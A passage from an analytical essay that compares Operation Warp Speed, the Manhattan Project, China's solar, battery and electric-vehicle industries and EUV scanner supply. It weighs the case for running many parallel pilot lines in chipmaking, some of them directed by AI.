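That is about 0.3% of what the US economy produces in a month. The calculation also leaves out the lives saved and the extra doses from a second successful vaccine. GAO's two reports imply that about 96,000 people in the United States died of Covid-19 between 5 February and 27 March 2021.

The same calculation is much less favourable for an ordinary product. Suppose a company builds one $2 billion factory early, again with a 20% chance that the product works. On average it wastes $1.6 billion (80% of $2 billion) to save 1.2 months (20% of six months), so building early makes sense only if each month of delay costs more than about $1.3 billion. If the product has a 90% chance of working, the average waste falls to $200 million and the average saving rises to 5.4 months, so building early makes sense if each month of delay costs more than $37 million.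 A chipmaker could therefore have good reason to build ahead of its trials if its process is nearly proven, but probably should not if it still expects to change its machines.

### Eleven months instead of ten years

The scientific review *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* reports that vaccines have traditionally taken more than ten years to get from choosing a target to approval. Moderna and government scientists settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Phase 3, the large trial that tests whether a vaccine prevents disease, began on 27 July, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

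| Stage | Ordinary or earlier practice | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Design to approval or authorisation | More than 10 years | 11 months for Moderna |
| First human trial to phase 3 | 12 months for Ebola, also an emergency | 19 weeks for Moderna |
| Review of phase 2 data before phase 3 | 6 months at one company | 3 weeks at the same company |
| Animal studies | Largely before human trials | Partly alongside human trials |
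| Large-scale manufacturing | Mostly after the trials | During the trials |

Two vaccine companies told GAO that clinical trial phases usually run in sequence partly to save money. Each phase costs more than the last, and its results help a company decide whether to pay for the next. With the government sharing the financial risk, companies could prepare sites for phase 3 while still applying to begin phase 1. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1.

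All six first gathered safety and antibody data from a small number of people, so the companies still learned from one stage before starting the next. But they stopped waiting for the last participant, the final report and the next round of meetings. A chipmaker could do the same by starting a new trial as soon as the first wafers from the previous one showed a clear result.

Some delays remained that more volunteers or money could not have shortened. Moderna's two doses had to be 28 days apart, and participants were then monitored for side effects for about two months. Together these steps took up roughly 90 of the 144 days between the start of phase 3 and authorisation.

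Enrolling more people could, however, shorten the wait for infections. A trial can show that a vaccine works only after enough unvaccinated participants have caught the disease. Suppose researchers need 150 infections, the vaccine prevents almost all infections, and 0.5% of the unvaccinated group catch the disease each month. A trial of 3,000 people, half of them unvaccinated, would take 20 months. A trial of 30,000 would take two months, and one of 60,000 would take one. Slaoui and Hepburn planned trials of 30,000 to 50,000 people and used forecasts of the epidemic to choose the locations. This is one of the clearest cases in which running more trials at once, here on individual people, reduces waiting time.

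Manufacturing also had fixed delays. Many vaccines come from living cells, which need time to multiply. If cells double once a day, a thousandfold increase takes ten days, whether a company uses one tank or a hundred. Starting with twice as many cells saves only one day. Each batch must also pass quality checks before the company can release it. Officials told GAO that they could not reliably forecast supply more than about three weeks ahead, partly because this work is so unpredictable.

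One company told GAO that it had no time to find the smallest effective dose, so it chose one that was tolerable and very likely to work, knowing it might be more than people needed. If half the dose would have been enough, the same quantity of vaccine could have protected twice as many people. The company planned to look for a smaller dose later, much as a factory might start with a wasteful process and improve it during ramp-up.

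### Promised and delivered doses

At the White House announcement, Slaoui made his first public prediction of "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020. BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed’s successes, limitations and lessons* (2021) credits the programme with the fastest vaccine development in history but calls that prediction too optimistic by an order of magnitude.

Companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, about a third of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna were due to supply by the end of March. The two companies released an average of 8 million doses a week from December to mid-February. From 22 February to 29 March, the average was 24 million across all three authorised vaccines. The total reached 226 million by 29 March, with only a small part from Janssen, so Pfizer and Moderna probably met their March target. At 24 million a week, the total would have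 passed 300 million in April, ahead of the mid-2021 target in Slaoui and Hepburn's plan.

Preparing factories before authorisation gave the United States its first vaccine doses within days of the FDA's decision, but the factories still had to ramp up production. One company told GAO that vaccine production generally rises gradually. Plants also needed trained staff and scarce supplies. The government arranged for 16 military personnel to do quality control at two sites until the plants could hire enough staff.

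One of the sites with military quality-control staff belonged to Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer that made the active ingredient for both the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines. In early 2021, material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a batch of Janssen's and made it unusable. Making both vaccines at one site put scarce capacity to use quickly, but it risked cross-contamination. It also made the two viral-vector vaccines, which were supposed to succeed or fail independently, partly dependent on the same factory.

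Novavax's $1.6 billion government production contract, signed in July 2020, meant it did not have to wait for money, but its engineers still had to solve the manufacturing problems. On 2 February 2021, with phase 3 already under way, the company still had not finished scaling up its process and proving that the process worked reliably. The FDA did not authorise its vaccine until July 2022.

The results of its first human trial forced Sanofi to postpone large-scale manufacturing and run a new phase 2 trial, which started in February 2021. Under the original plan, the company would already have been well into phase 3 by then. Building capacity early saves no time if the developers have to change the product after an early trial.

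### Rival uranium plants that became one

The Manhattan Project took greater technical risks. An atomic bomb needed either plutonium, a newly discovered element that reactors could produce, or uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium. Uranium-235 is hard to separate because it is chemically almost identical to the rest and only slightly lighter. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that scientists had identified seven ways to separate it by 1941.

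In October 1942 the project's director, General Leslie Groves, asked scientists how accurate their estimate was of the material a bomb would need. They said it was correct to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere from ten to a thousand guests. But US officials feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so by November they had decided to skip the pilot phase and go straight from research to full-scale production.

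The Manhattan Project built two rival uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Y-12 used magnets to bend beams of uranium atoms, because lighter atoms curve more sharply. K-25 pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. James Conant, a scientific leader of the project, had argued that unforeseeable delays might make one method finish six months or a year after another, so dropping one early might mean dropping the fastest. Each plant cost roughly half a billion dollars, out of about $2 billion for the whole project.

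By the spring of 1944 neither plant had enriched uranium enough. That June, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested a third method, thermal diffusion, which the project had rejected at the start. It would enrich the uranium only slightly, and the other plants would then enrich it further. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of an experimental Navy plant, an early example of numbering-up. The new plant, S-50, began production in early 1945.

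Running the plants in sequence helped because a magnetic separator can process only a limited number of atoms a day, so doubling the share of uranium-235 in its feed roughly doubles the uranium-235 it produces. Managers planned in February 1945 to send material from S-50 to K-25 and then to Y-12, and K-25's performance confirmed that order in April.

Lenfle concludes that earlier writers were wrong to treat parallel projects as races with one eventual winner. Managers can also combine projects, move people between them or add new ones. This idea is useful for pilot lines, but only within limits. The uranium plants could feed one another because they all produced the same material at different levels of enrichment. Two recipes for the same chip layer usually can't be combined this way, because a wafer needs the layer only once and each recipe may require different steps before and after it.

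The project had a problem with plutonium that early spending could not fix. Los Alamos had given priority to a bomb design that worked for uranium and, as far as anyone knew, would work for plutonium too. In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor. It split spontaneously five times as often as the earlier sample, which had come from a particle accelerator, and by July it was clear that the preferred design would never work with it. Extra design teams could not have measured this rate in reactor-made plutonium before a reactor had made some, so the problem added a round, in the terms used for pilot lines.

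The laboratory still had to go through the extra round, but it did not have to start from nothing, because a small group had been working on a second design as a backup. Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos around that design within two weeks, and the design passed its test a year later, on 16 July 1945.

These parallel efforts were few compared with hundreds of pilot lines. Lenfle reports that RAND researchers later found little value in adding approaches beyond the third or fourth. Their finding concerned costly development projects with very different designs, so it does not apply directly to small variations of one recipe. It is more relevant to a company that wants to build many complete factories, each using a different process.

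### How far the two successes generalise

Both programmes are famous because they succeeded. If writers study only successful crash programmes and find parallel work in all of them, they can't tell whether it caused the success, because failed programmes may have used it just as often. Neither programme can be compared with a slower version of itself either. Lenfle thinks a more patient Manhattan Project would probably have taken years longer, which is plausible but untested.

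Not every successful crash programme explored several solutions in parallel. In *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (2016), Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil compare the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the US programme for submarine-launched missiles. They found that Polaris managers concentrated on controlling the design process instead, and they attribute the difference to the knowledge that each project started with. The Manhattan Project didn't rely on parallel work alone either, and its scientists still needed many successive rounds of trials. According to a paper by Lenfle and a co-author, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (2020), the project combined parallel trials with trial and error.

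The vaccine programme relied heavily on earlier research, so the 11 months from design to authorisation leave out years of work on the vaccine platforms. Moderna and Pfizer's partner BioNTech were already developing mRNA vaccines and could replace the genetic sequence with one from the new virus, as *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* explains. All six companies told GAO that experience with their platform had helped with steps they would normally repeat for each new vaccine. One could draw on more than ten earlier animal safety studies. *Developing Covid-19 Vaccines at Pandemic Speed* (Lurie, Saville and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar reason why an influenza vaccine arrived relatively quickly in the 2009 pandemic.

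The Manhattan Project had less practical knowledge to build on, but its scientists already understood the basic physics of a chain reaction, and Enrico Fermi's team achieved one in December 1942. Rapidus is in a somewhat similar position because it can start from IBM's test chip. A company with an entirely new kind of product would take a much larger risk by building the factory first.

Both programmes also had an unusually simple test of success. A vaccine had to prevent disease safely, and a bomb had to explode. Neither had to meet the cost target that normally marks the end of a ramp-up, because the buyer was the government, which cared far more about time than about the price of each dose or each kilogram of uranium. A chipmaker has to produce millions of working chips cheaply enough to win customers from an established supplier, so it could start production on time with a yield of 20%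 and still fail as a business.

AI direction might make it easier to see the whole project, understand how its parts relate and move resources between them. Lenfle considers it essential that somebody can do this, and Groves and Oppenheimer were among the few people who could. *Maintaining Warp Speed* similarly reports that vaccine developers preferred Operation Warp Speed's central leadership, which could release money quickly, to the usual division of responsibility among agencies. With hundreds of pilot lines, a system that could follow every result would be even more useful, provided it was given the authority to act.

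The search for an HIV vaccine is a counterexample, though it was never a single crash programme. According to AVAC's *From the Lab to the Jab* (2023), a report by an HIV-prevention organisation, some of the methods that sped up Covid-19 vaccines came from HIV research, including running trials in parallel and preparing early for large-scale production. Yet AJMC's *5 Vaccines Under Development That Would Change the World* (2026) still lists an HIV vaccine as under development. The latest advance it describes is an mRNA method that, for the first time, primes people's immune systems towards making antibodies against many strains of the virus. Companies could have built HIV vaccine factories years ago, but they would still have no working vaccine to make.

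## Many Chinese firms trying at once

Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccines, and the Manhattan Project tried a few ways to make bomb material. China's solar, battery and electric-vehicle industries are a much larger case of parallel effort, with hundreds of firms and nobody in overall charge. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,718 Chinese firms that made solar panels between 2004 and 2020. The world price of panels fell by 91% from 2004 to 2019, and by 2019 Chinese firms were filing 89% of the world's solar patents.

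A popular explanation is that these industries learned fast because so many firms ran their own trials. Xing, Liu and Zhang credit the rise of Chinese electric vehicles partly to intense competition, broad participation and a dense network of local suppliers, though they think these worked only in combination with government policy. If the explanation is right, it is good evidence for running many pilot lines at once. But the same firms also built much bigger factories and received large subsidies, which would have lowered costs even without more trials.

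### How one firm's trial helps the others

Suppose 50 battery makers each spend a year on a different way of coating electrodes, and one of them finds a method that halves its scrap. A rival can take the product apart, hire an engineer who worked on it, or order the same coating machine from the same supplier. By the end of the second year, most of the firms could be using the better method. A single firm trying one method a year would need about 25 years, on average, to find it.

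Firms learn different things from each way of copying. Taking apart a rival's product shows what the rival made, but often not how it was made. An engineer who changes employers also knows which methods failed, so the new employer can skip those trials. An equipment maker that has dealt with the problems of installing a machine in ten factories can deliver the eleventh machine with settings that already work.

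Local governments added to the number of firms. IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China* describes how the industry grew at first with help from local authorities, not from a central plan. By 2020, 43 of the 358 cities that Banares-Sanchez and colleagues studied had adopted at least one solar subsidy. City officials could win promotion by expanding the local economy, so they had a reason to support local solar firms even when a neighbouring city already had some.

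There is some evidence that the benefits spread. In slides from July 2026, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues report that when a city adopted a solar subsidy, solar firms in adjacent cities sold more and filed about 45% more patents. They conclude that these gains outweighed any business the neighbours lost. This is consistent with copying, but the neighbours may also have filed more patents because they were selling more. The main statistical studies don't track engineers' job moves or sales of machines, so it is uncertain how much either contributed.

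### From PERC to TOPCon

The latest change in solar-cell design shows how fast a proven process can spread among Chinese firms. A solar cell is a thin silicon wafer. Light frees electrons in the silicon, and they flow out through metal contacts. Some fall back into place before they get out, mostly at the wafer's surfaces and where metal touches the silicon.

A PERC cell (passivated emitter and rear cell) reduces these losses with an insulating layer on the back of the wafer. The metal touches the silicon only through small openings in this layer, but electrons are still lost at those openings. A TOPCon cell (tunnel oxide passivated contact) instead has an oxide layer one or two nanometres thick, covered by a layer of specially treated silicon. Electrons tunnel through the oxide, so the metal on the back can collect them without touching the wafer.

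Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Australia developed PERC in the 1980s, and Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems presented TOPCon in 2013. The figures below are rounded from the China Photovoltaic Industry Association's annual roadmaps.

| Year | PERC market share | TOPCon market share | Typical PERC efficiency | Typical TOPCon efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
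| 2022 | 88% | 8% | 23.2% | 24.5% |
| 2023 | 73% | 23% | 23.4% | 25.0% |
| 2024 | 21% | 71% | 23.5% | 25.4% |

By 2024 a TOPCon cell produced about 8% more power than a PERC cell of the same size because it was more efficient, meaning it turned a larger share of the light's energy into electricity. PERC was close to its practical efficiency limit, so every manufacturer had a reason to switch, and many could convert an existing line by adding a few machines.

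Firms chose different cell designs. JinkoSolar opened large TOPCon factories in early 2022, while LONGi put much of its effort into back-contact cells, which have all their metal on the rear. Others chose heterojunction cells, which combine two forms of silicon. If TOPCon had run into trouble, the industry would already have had factories making the alternatives. TOPCon won, and equipment makers then helped improve it. In 2023 and 2024, for instance, they sold many TOPCon producers a laser tool that improves the metal contacts.

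TOPCon took nine years to go from its first presentation to 8% of the market, and only two more to reach 71%. Having many firms helps explain the second period, because dozens of factories could install the new machines in the same months. TOPCon's history is much weaker evidence that having many firms shortens the development of a new process, which is the slow part for a company like Rapidus.

Fast copying also meant that no producer kept its advantage for long. According to VnExpress' *Khủng hoảng thừa thiết bị điện mặt trời Trung Quốc*, China's industry ministry now wants stronger intellectual property protection to help stabilise the solar industry. That would give firms more reason to pay for trials, but rivals would learn less from those trials.

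### What made batteries and panels cheaper

Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, estimated how much battery makers learned from their own production. Battery costs are trade secrets, so they inferred costs from the prices of electric vehicles sold in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020. Efficient firms also sell more, which can make experience look more useful than it is. To correct for this, they used differences in subsidies. A supplier whose customers sold cars in countries with generous subsidies gained experience faster, for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency.

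Barwick and colleagues first estimated that costs fell by 7.5% each time a supplier's total output doubled, then revised the figure to 9.2%. Both are lower than most published learning rates. Battery makers therefore learned no more than usual from each doubling, but their output doubled many times in a few years.

Barwick and colleagues also tested whether suppliers learned from rivals in the same country. A battery made by a rival gave a supplier only 4.4% as much experience as making one itself, compared with about 30% for memory chips in Irwin and Klenow's study. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that suppliers learned little from each battery a rival made. For suppliers outside the top six, learning from rivals still made up 56% of all learning by the end of the period, because the leaders had made so many more batteries.

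The results may also count some copying as industry-wide technical progress. If every supplier adopts a better coating method in 2017, the calculation attributes the saving to this general trend, even if one firm discovered the method and the rest copied it. Barwick and colleagues could not separate learning across borders from the trend.

In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik wrote an equation for the cost of a solar panel in terms of its efficiency, the silicon it uses, the size of the factory and other factors. They calculated how much each change contributed to the fall in cost from $29 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, and attributed each change to research, scale or experience.

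| | Batteries, first version | Batteries, revised | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2013–2020 | 2013–2020 | 1980–2012 |
| Experience | 35.5% | 42% | 7% |
| Research or industry-wide technology | 39.9% | 34% | 59% |
| Scale | in "other" | in "other" | 22% |
| Other, including input prices | 24.6% | 24% | 12% |

The revised battery figures come from Stanford SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary of the study. The shares for experience differ so much partly because the studies define experience differently. Barwick and colleagues include any saving that grows with a firm's own output, such as savings from engineers retuning a machine. Kavlak and colleagues include only small improvements from routine production, mainly the rise in yield from 75% to 95%. They count work on an experimental production line as research, so most of what a pilot line does would fall under the 59%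 they attribute to research.

Counting both research and experience, trials of any kind could account for at most about two-thirds of the fall in solar costs and three-quarters of the fall in battery costs. The true shares are probably lower. The solar figure includes work in public laboratories around the world, and a single firm could have run some of the same trials. The case for parallel lines depends on how much longer one firm would have taken, which none of these studies estimates.

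Banares-Sanchez and colleagues come closest, because they estimate what would have happened with less support for solar firms. They compared cities that adopted subsidies with a weighted mix of other cities that had followed similar trends before the subsidies. Subsidies raised the number of solar patents by 64%, or 8.4 a year in an average city, and brought in more firms. In their model of the whole economy, the subsidies account for 45% of the growth in solar innovation and half of the fall in prices.

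Research subsidies gave the best value for money in the model. But every city that offered them also offered production subsidies, so this result depends more on the model's assumptions than the other results do. It suggests that governments could have got more learning from fewer factories by paying for trials directly.

### The cost of so many attempts

Duplicated factories have probably cost these industries far more than duplicated trials. VnExpress, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes the excess solar capacity to generous local incentives around 2020. Solar panel prices halved in 2023 and fell by another quarter in 2024. The price of polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make wafers, fell from 230,000 yuan a tonne to 65,000, and then by another 40% in 2024.

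Such price falls are weak evidence of learning, because anyone who fits a learning curve to them will mistake some of the producers' losses for progress. By September 2026, polysilicon was selling below its average production cost, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). Battery pack prices also fell 8% in 2025, partly because of excess Chinese capacity, according to evmagz's report on BloombergNEF's annual survey.

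Dividing production among many firms can also mean smaller factories. In Kavlak and colleagues' model, labour, power and equipment cost 46% less per panel in a plant ten times as large. Those costs were 35% of the total in 2012. Panels from ten 100-megawatt plants would therefore cost about 30% more than panels from one 1,000-megawatt plant.

The number of electric vehicle brands in China was still rising in 2025. The consultancy AlixPartners counted 143 brands that sold at least one electric vehicle there that year, 46 of which sold no more than 1,000, according to Soha's *Cú sốc xe điện*, a Vietnamese version of an article in The Economist. Firms launched 23 brands and ended nine. That net gain of 14 matches the consultancy's earlier count of 129 brands in 2024, reported in Marcoli's *Molti marchi cinesi potrebbero sparire nel 2026*.

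These figures count brands, so they overstate the number of independent experiments. Geely alone has more than ten brands. Ten companies sold at least a million vehicles each in 2025 and together made 84% of total sales, which suggests that the serious attempts number in the tens. A chart reported by AutoPro's *Thương hiệu ô tô Trung Quốc cạnh tranh khốc liệt* (2026) in October shows 109 Chinese car brands, but it counts brands differently, so the lower figure doesn't mean that 34 brands have disappeared.

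Some firms have failed. Libertatea's *China are 129 de mărci de mașini electrice* lists WM Motor, HiPhi, Jiyue and Evergrande Auto among those that went bankrupt or suspended operations. Hozon, which made the Neta brand, stopped paying many of its staff in 2025, and angry employees cornered the founder in his Shanghai office. Marcoli reports that many car plants were running below 60% of capacity in early 2026, and that AlixPartners expects only about 15 brands to be financially sound by 2030.

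More often, weak brands survive inside larger groups. In September 2026, the carmaker Changan began to combine the planning, finance and other office functions of its Avatr and Deepal brands while keeping both on sale (Zhou, 2026, *China's Auto Industry Is Entering an Era of "Slow Consolidation, Deep Restructuring"*). This avoids duplicated work, but it also means that the same people increasingly plan what appear to be two separate attempts.

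### Beijing's campaign against price wars

Chinese officials call this kind of competition "involution", meaning that everyone works harder and nobody gains. Their campaign against it had been running for more than a year by late 2026. Trivium China's *Beijing's Involution Toolkit* says the campaign "hasn't worked".

Selling below cost was already illegal, but firms got around the rule by leaving discounts, shipping or warranties out of their accounts. Regulators have therefore set new standards for calculating the cost of a car, and similar ones apply to solar products. Large carmakers have promised to pay suppliers within 60 days instead of the usual 170 or so. From April 2027 the government will cut the tax rebate on exported electric vehicles from 13% to 9%, which will make it harder for firms to sell their surplus cheaply abroad.

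In the solar industry, eight polysilicon makers pledged in August 2026 not to sell below a standard measure of cost (Zhang, 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). At a later meeting in Hangzhou, solar producers reportedly agreed on a plan to limit capacity and on minimum prices, including 43,000 yuan a tonne for polysilicon, 0.79 yuan per watt for TOPCon cells and 0.86 yuan for back-contact cells, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*陸太陽光電業者再開反內捲會議 這次劃定材料報價底線*).

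On 18 November 2026 Liu Hanyuan, chairman of the solar company Tongwei, said the campaign had not yet had much effect. *刘汉元：多晶硅行业最有条件“反内卷”成功* (李, 2026) reports his estimate that the industry was using only about half its capacity. Demand had also dropped, with new solar installations in China down 53.9% in the first three quarters of the year. Liu was more hopeful about polysilicon, because the world has fewer than 20 producers and the top five or six have over 80% of the capacity.

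He may be right that a handful of firms can agree on output more easily than hundreds. Such an agreement could speed up or slow down learning. Higher prices would leave firms with more money for trials, but a guaranteed minimum price reduces the pressure to find a cheaper process.

### Subsidies, scale and short rounds

Subsidies are the most common rival explanation for China's success. In the revised battery study, subsidies to buyers alone would have raised electric-vehicle sales by 28% from 2013 to 2020, and learning alone by 95%. Together they raised sales by 204%, more than the sum of the two effects, because extra sales gave suppliers more experience, which lowered prices and brought in more buyers. *Industrial Policies and Innovation* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues) also found that a 10% increase in financial incentives led carmakers and battery producers to develop about 4% more electric-vehicle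 innovations.

Subsidies paid for many of the parallel trials, so the two explanations partly overlap. But the battery industry's most successful policy favoured a few firms. Barwick and colleagues explain that from January 2016 to June 2019, China gave purchase subsidies only to vehicles with batteries from approved domestic suppliers. Sales of the two leading suppliers, BYD and CATL, grew much faster than those of their main foreign rivals.

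In 2014, batteries from the top Chinese suppliers cost about $750 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $650 for South Korean batteries and $550 for Japanese ones. The Chinese suppliers caught up with South Korea by 2018 and with Japan by 2020. Barwick and colleagues think the policy sped up learning in China partly because it concentrated sales in the top suppliers. This is the best evidence in these studies against the idea that an industry needs many separate firms to learn quickly.

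Wilson and colleagues noted that bigger factories account for over a third of the fall in solar panel costs from 2001 to 2012. A typical factory grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts a year over that period. Kavlak and colleagues attribute only 3% of the fall in costs to cheaper silicon. Chinese solar firms sold mostly abroad until 2009, so a large home market can't explain their early growth. The home market has mattered much more for electric vehicles.

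Solar firms may also have learned fast because they get results quickly. A cell goes through about a dozen main steps in a day or two, and the factory measures each cell's efficiency at the end. A chip can take three months, and in that time a solar engineer could run more than 40 rounds of tests. Solar firms might therefore have learned fast even if there had been far fewer of them.

Chipmaking also shows that having many firms isn't essential. Barwick and colleagues compare battery making to chipmaking because engineers in both industries learn mainly by adjusting a complicated process, not by getting faster at manual work. Yet chips kept improving for decades while the number of firms making the most advanced ones fell to three or four. A leading chip factory costs far too much for hundreds of firms to build one each, but a single company can run dozens of trials at a time inside it.

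### One director or many owners

Suppose eight battery makers of equal size learn from one another at the rate that Barwick and colleagues estimated. Each firm benefits from its own experience plus 4.4% of that of its seven rivals, for a total of 1.31 times its own. If an AI-directed effort shared every result among them, each would benefit from eight times its own experience. At the matching learning rate, a 7.5% fall in cost with each doubling of experience, this would lower costs by 18%. If rivals already learned from one another as much as memory-chip makers did, the saving would be 10%.

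A single effort would also have more reason to run trials. In Barwick and colleagues' simulations, CATL kept 22% of the total gain from its own additional experience, and the rest went to carmakers and their customers. A company in that position will turn down many trials that would be worthwhile for the industry as a whole. A government that paid for the whole effort could consider the full benefit when deciding which trials to run.

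Variety is harder to judge. Suppose three new cell designs are competing, and experts put their chances of winning at 60%, 25% and 15%. A director who backs only the favourite has a 60% chance of being right. If eight firms choose independently, and each firm's chance of picking a design equals that design's chance of winning, there is a 93% chance that at least one firm backs the winner. The director can do better still by giving each design at least one line, which would be easy with hundreds of lines.

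That works only for designs the director has thought of, and only if the director keeps funding the unlikely ones after a few bad results. Separate firms often persist because their owners disagree with everyone else or have already built the factory. This wastes a lot of money, but occasionally the stubborn firm is right. An AI system could imitate this persistence by giving some teams their own budgets and letting them work for several rounds without seeing the others' results. But teams that all used the same model might still overlook the same possibilities.

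Shared knowledge would not remove the ramp-up at each new plant either. Barwick and colleagues cite the battery factory that Tesla and Panasonic opened in Nevada in 2017, which at first scrapped 80% to 90% of what it made. Panasonic was already one of the world's most experienced battery makers, yet it needed years to cut the scrap rate to 15%.

China's solar factories would be a cheap place to try central direction because their lines are already built and half idle. The owners would first have to agree to share their failures with one another, and so far they have struggled even to agree on a price.

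## Scarce machines: lithography and other slow-to-build tools

The supply of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners limits how many complete pilot lines anyone can run for advanced chip processes, however good the software that directs the lines. These scanners print the finest patterns on a wafer, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells them. A solar company that wants more pilot lines, by contrast, can order equipment from many suppliers.

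### How a scanner prints a pattern

Engineers coat a wafer with photoresist, a material that changes chemically when exposed to light. The scanner then projects a pattern onto the coating from a mask, which works like a stencil. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in the best older machines, so it can print much finer lines.

In the March 2026 interview *Dylan Patel*, the head of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis explains how an EUV lithography machine works. It releases tiny droplets of tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two hits spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third makes it so hot that it gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine sends it through a vacuum and directs it with mirrors instead of lenses. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions while the light scans an area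 of 26 by 33 millimetres, and the machine repeats this dozens of times to cover the wafer.

A wafer for the 3-nanometre generation of chips goes through about 70 rounds of printing, of which about 20 use EUV. Each new pattern has to line up with the ones below it to within about three nanometres.

ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in California, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, which have many extremely thin coatings. A small fault in the shape or coating of one mirror can spoil the image. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss do this work, and they need years of specialised training. ASML takes many months to assemble and test each scanner in the Netherlands, take it apart, fly it to the customer in several planes, and rebuild and retest it.

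### How many ASML can build

ASML sells a standard EUV scanner and a high-aperture one, which collects light over a wider angle to print finer details. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its annual report, and the later figures from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

| Year | Standard scanners | High-aperture scanners |
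|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | 2 |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 |
| 2026 (planned) | about 65 | no published target |
| 2027 (planned) | about 85 | no published target |
| 2028 (possible) | about 110 | no published target |

In the third quarter of 2026, ASML received €4.1 billion for 17 EUV scanners, or about €240 million each. High-aperture machines cost more. In 2025, ASML sold two more of them than the year before and its revenue from them rose by €0.7 billion, which implies a price of roughly €350 million each.

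ASML had an order backlog of €38.8 billion at the end of 2025. EUV machines made up €25.5 billion of this, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*. At €240 million each, that is about 106 scanners, or more than two years of output at the 2025 rate.

Customers are already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that ASML is not yet accepting those orders and wants large down payments on the ones it does accept. A new customer can still get a machine sooner. Elon Musk's planned Terafab chip factory will reportedly receive its first EUV scanner in mid-2027 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*, 2026).

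### How many pilot lines that could equip

Rapidus opened its pilot line in the same month that its first scanner printed its first wafer, so a line can start with one machine. If chipmakers set aside 10% of each year's standard scanners for development and gave each line one, the machines built in 2026 would equip six or seven lines, and those built in 2028 would equip 11. At the 2028 rate, equipping 200 lines would take 18 years, and the scanners alone would cost about €48 billion.

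However, lines can share scanners. Companies already develop processes on shared equipment at imec, a Belgian research centre that runs the NanoIC pilot line, and at the Albany NanoTech complex in New York State.

The number of lines that can share a scanner depends on the scanner's speed. A line that starts 500 wafers a month, in 20 batches of 25, and prints 20 EUV layers on each wafer would need 10,000 exposures a month. Patel assumes that a scanner exposes 75 wafers an hour and is available 90% of the time. That gives 48,600 exposures in a 30-day month, enough for nearly five such lines. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour, enough for nearly 15 lines at the same availability. Layers that need more light take longer to expose than they would at the rated speed, so the real number is probably between the two.

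But the lines would have to queue for scanners. In the simple queueing model used for other chip-factory machines, if a scanner is busy for a fraction u of its available time, a batch spends 1 ÷ (1 − u) times as long there as it would with no queue. The table applies this to a development programme that gets 10% of a year's scanners. The lower number of lines in each range uses Patel's speed and the higher one uses ASML's.

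| Share of available time in use | Time at the scanner | Lines, 2026 output | Lines, 2028 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as long | 16 to 48 | 27 to 82 |
| 80% | 5 times as long | 25 to 78 | 43 to 131 |
| 90% | 10 times as long | 28 to 87 | 48 to 148 |

At Patel's speed, exposing a batch of 25 takes 20 minutes, so its 20 visits add up to less than seven hours. If the scanner is busy 90% of the time, those visits take almost three days including waiting, which is still short compared with the 90 days or so a batch may spend in the factory. At 98%, they take two weeks. Sharing is therefore a very good way to get more lines from a few scanners, as long as nobody tries to use the last few percent of capacity.

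These figures assume the scanner can go straight from one batch to the next. On a pilot line, engineers may want to change the mask, adjust the dose of light and expose a few test wafers first. If this setup takes an hour per visit, one line's 400 visits a month need 533 of the 648 available hours, so the scanner can serve only one line. A faster scanner would barely help, because most of the time goes to setup. Software could group batches that need the same mask and settings, but that gets harder as recipes become more varied.

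A breakdown would also stop every line that shares the machine. Sharing two scanners among 20 lines would be safer than assigning one to each group of ten.

A development programme could also use scanners that are already installed. Patel estimates that chipmakers have 250 to 300, so 10% of them would be about 27. At the scanner speed he gives and with 80% use, these could serve about 100 lines, but chipmakers would have to give up production. By his estimate, three and a half scanners need a year to print the chips for one gigawatt of AI data centres, which costs about $50 billion. Taking one scanner out of production for a year would therefore delay about $14 billion worth of data centres, many times the price of the machine.

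Short-loop trials, which cover only a few steps, often don't need an EUV scanner. Engineers can study polishing, cleaning or one of the 50 or so coarser layers on wafers that have never been through an EUV scanner.

### Will scanners limit the supply of AI chips?

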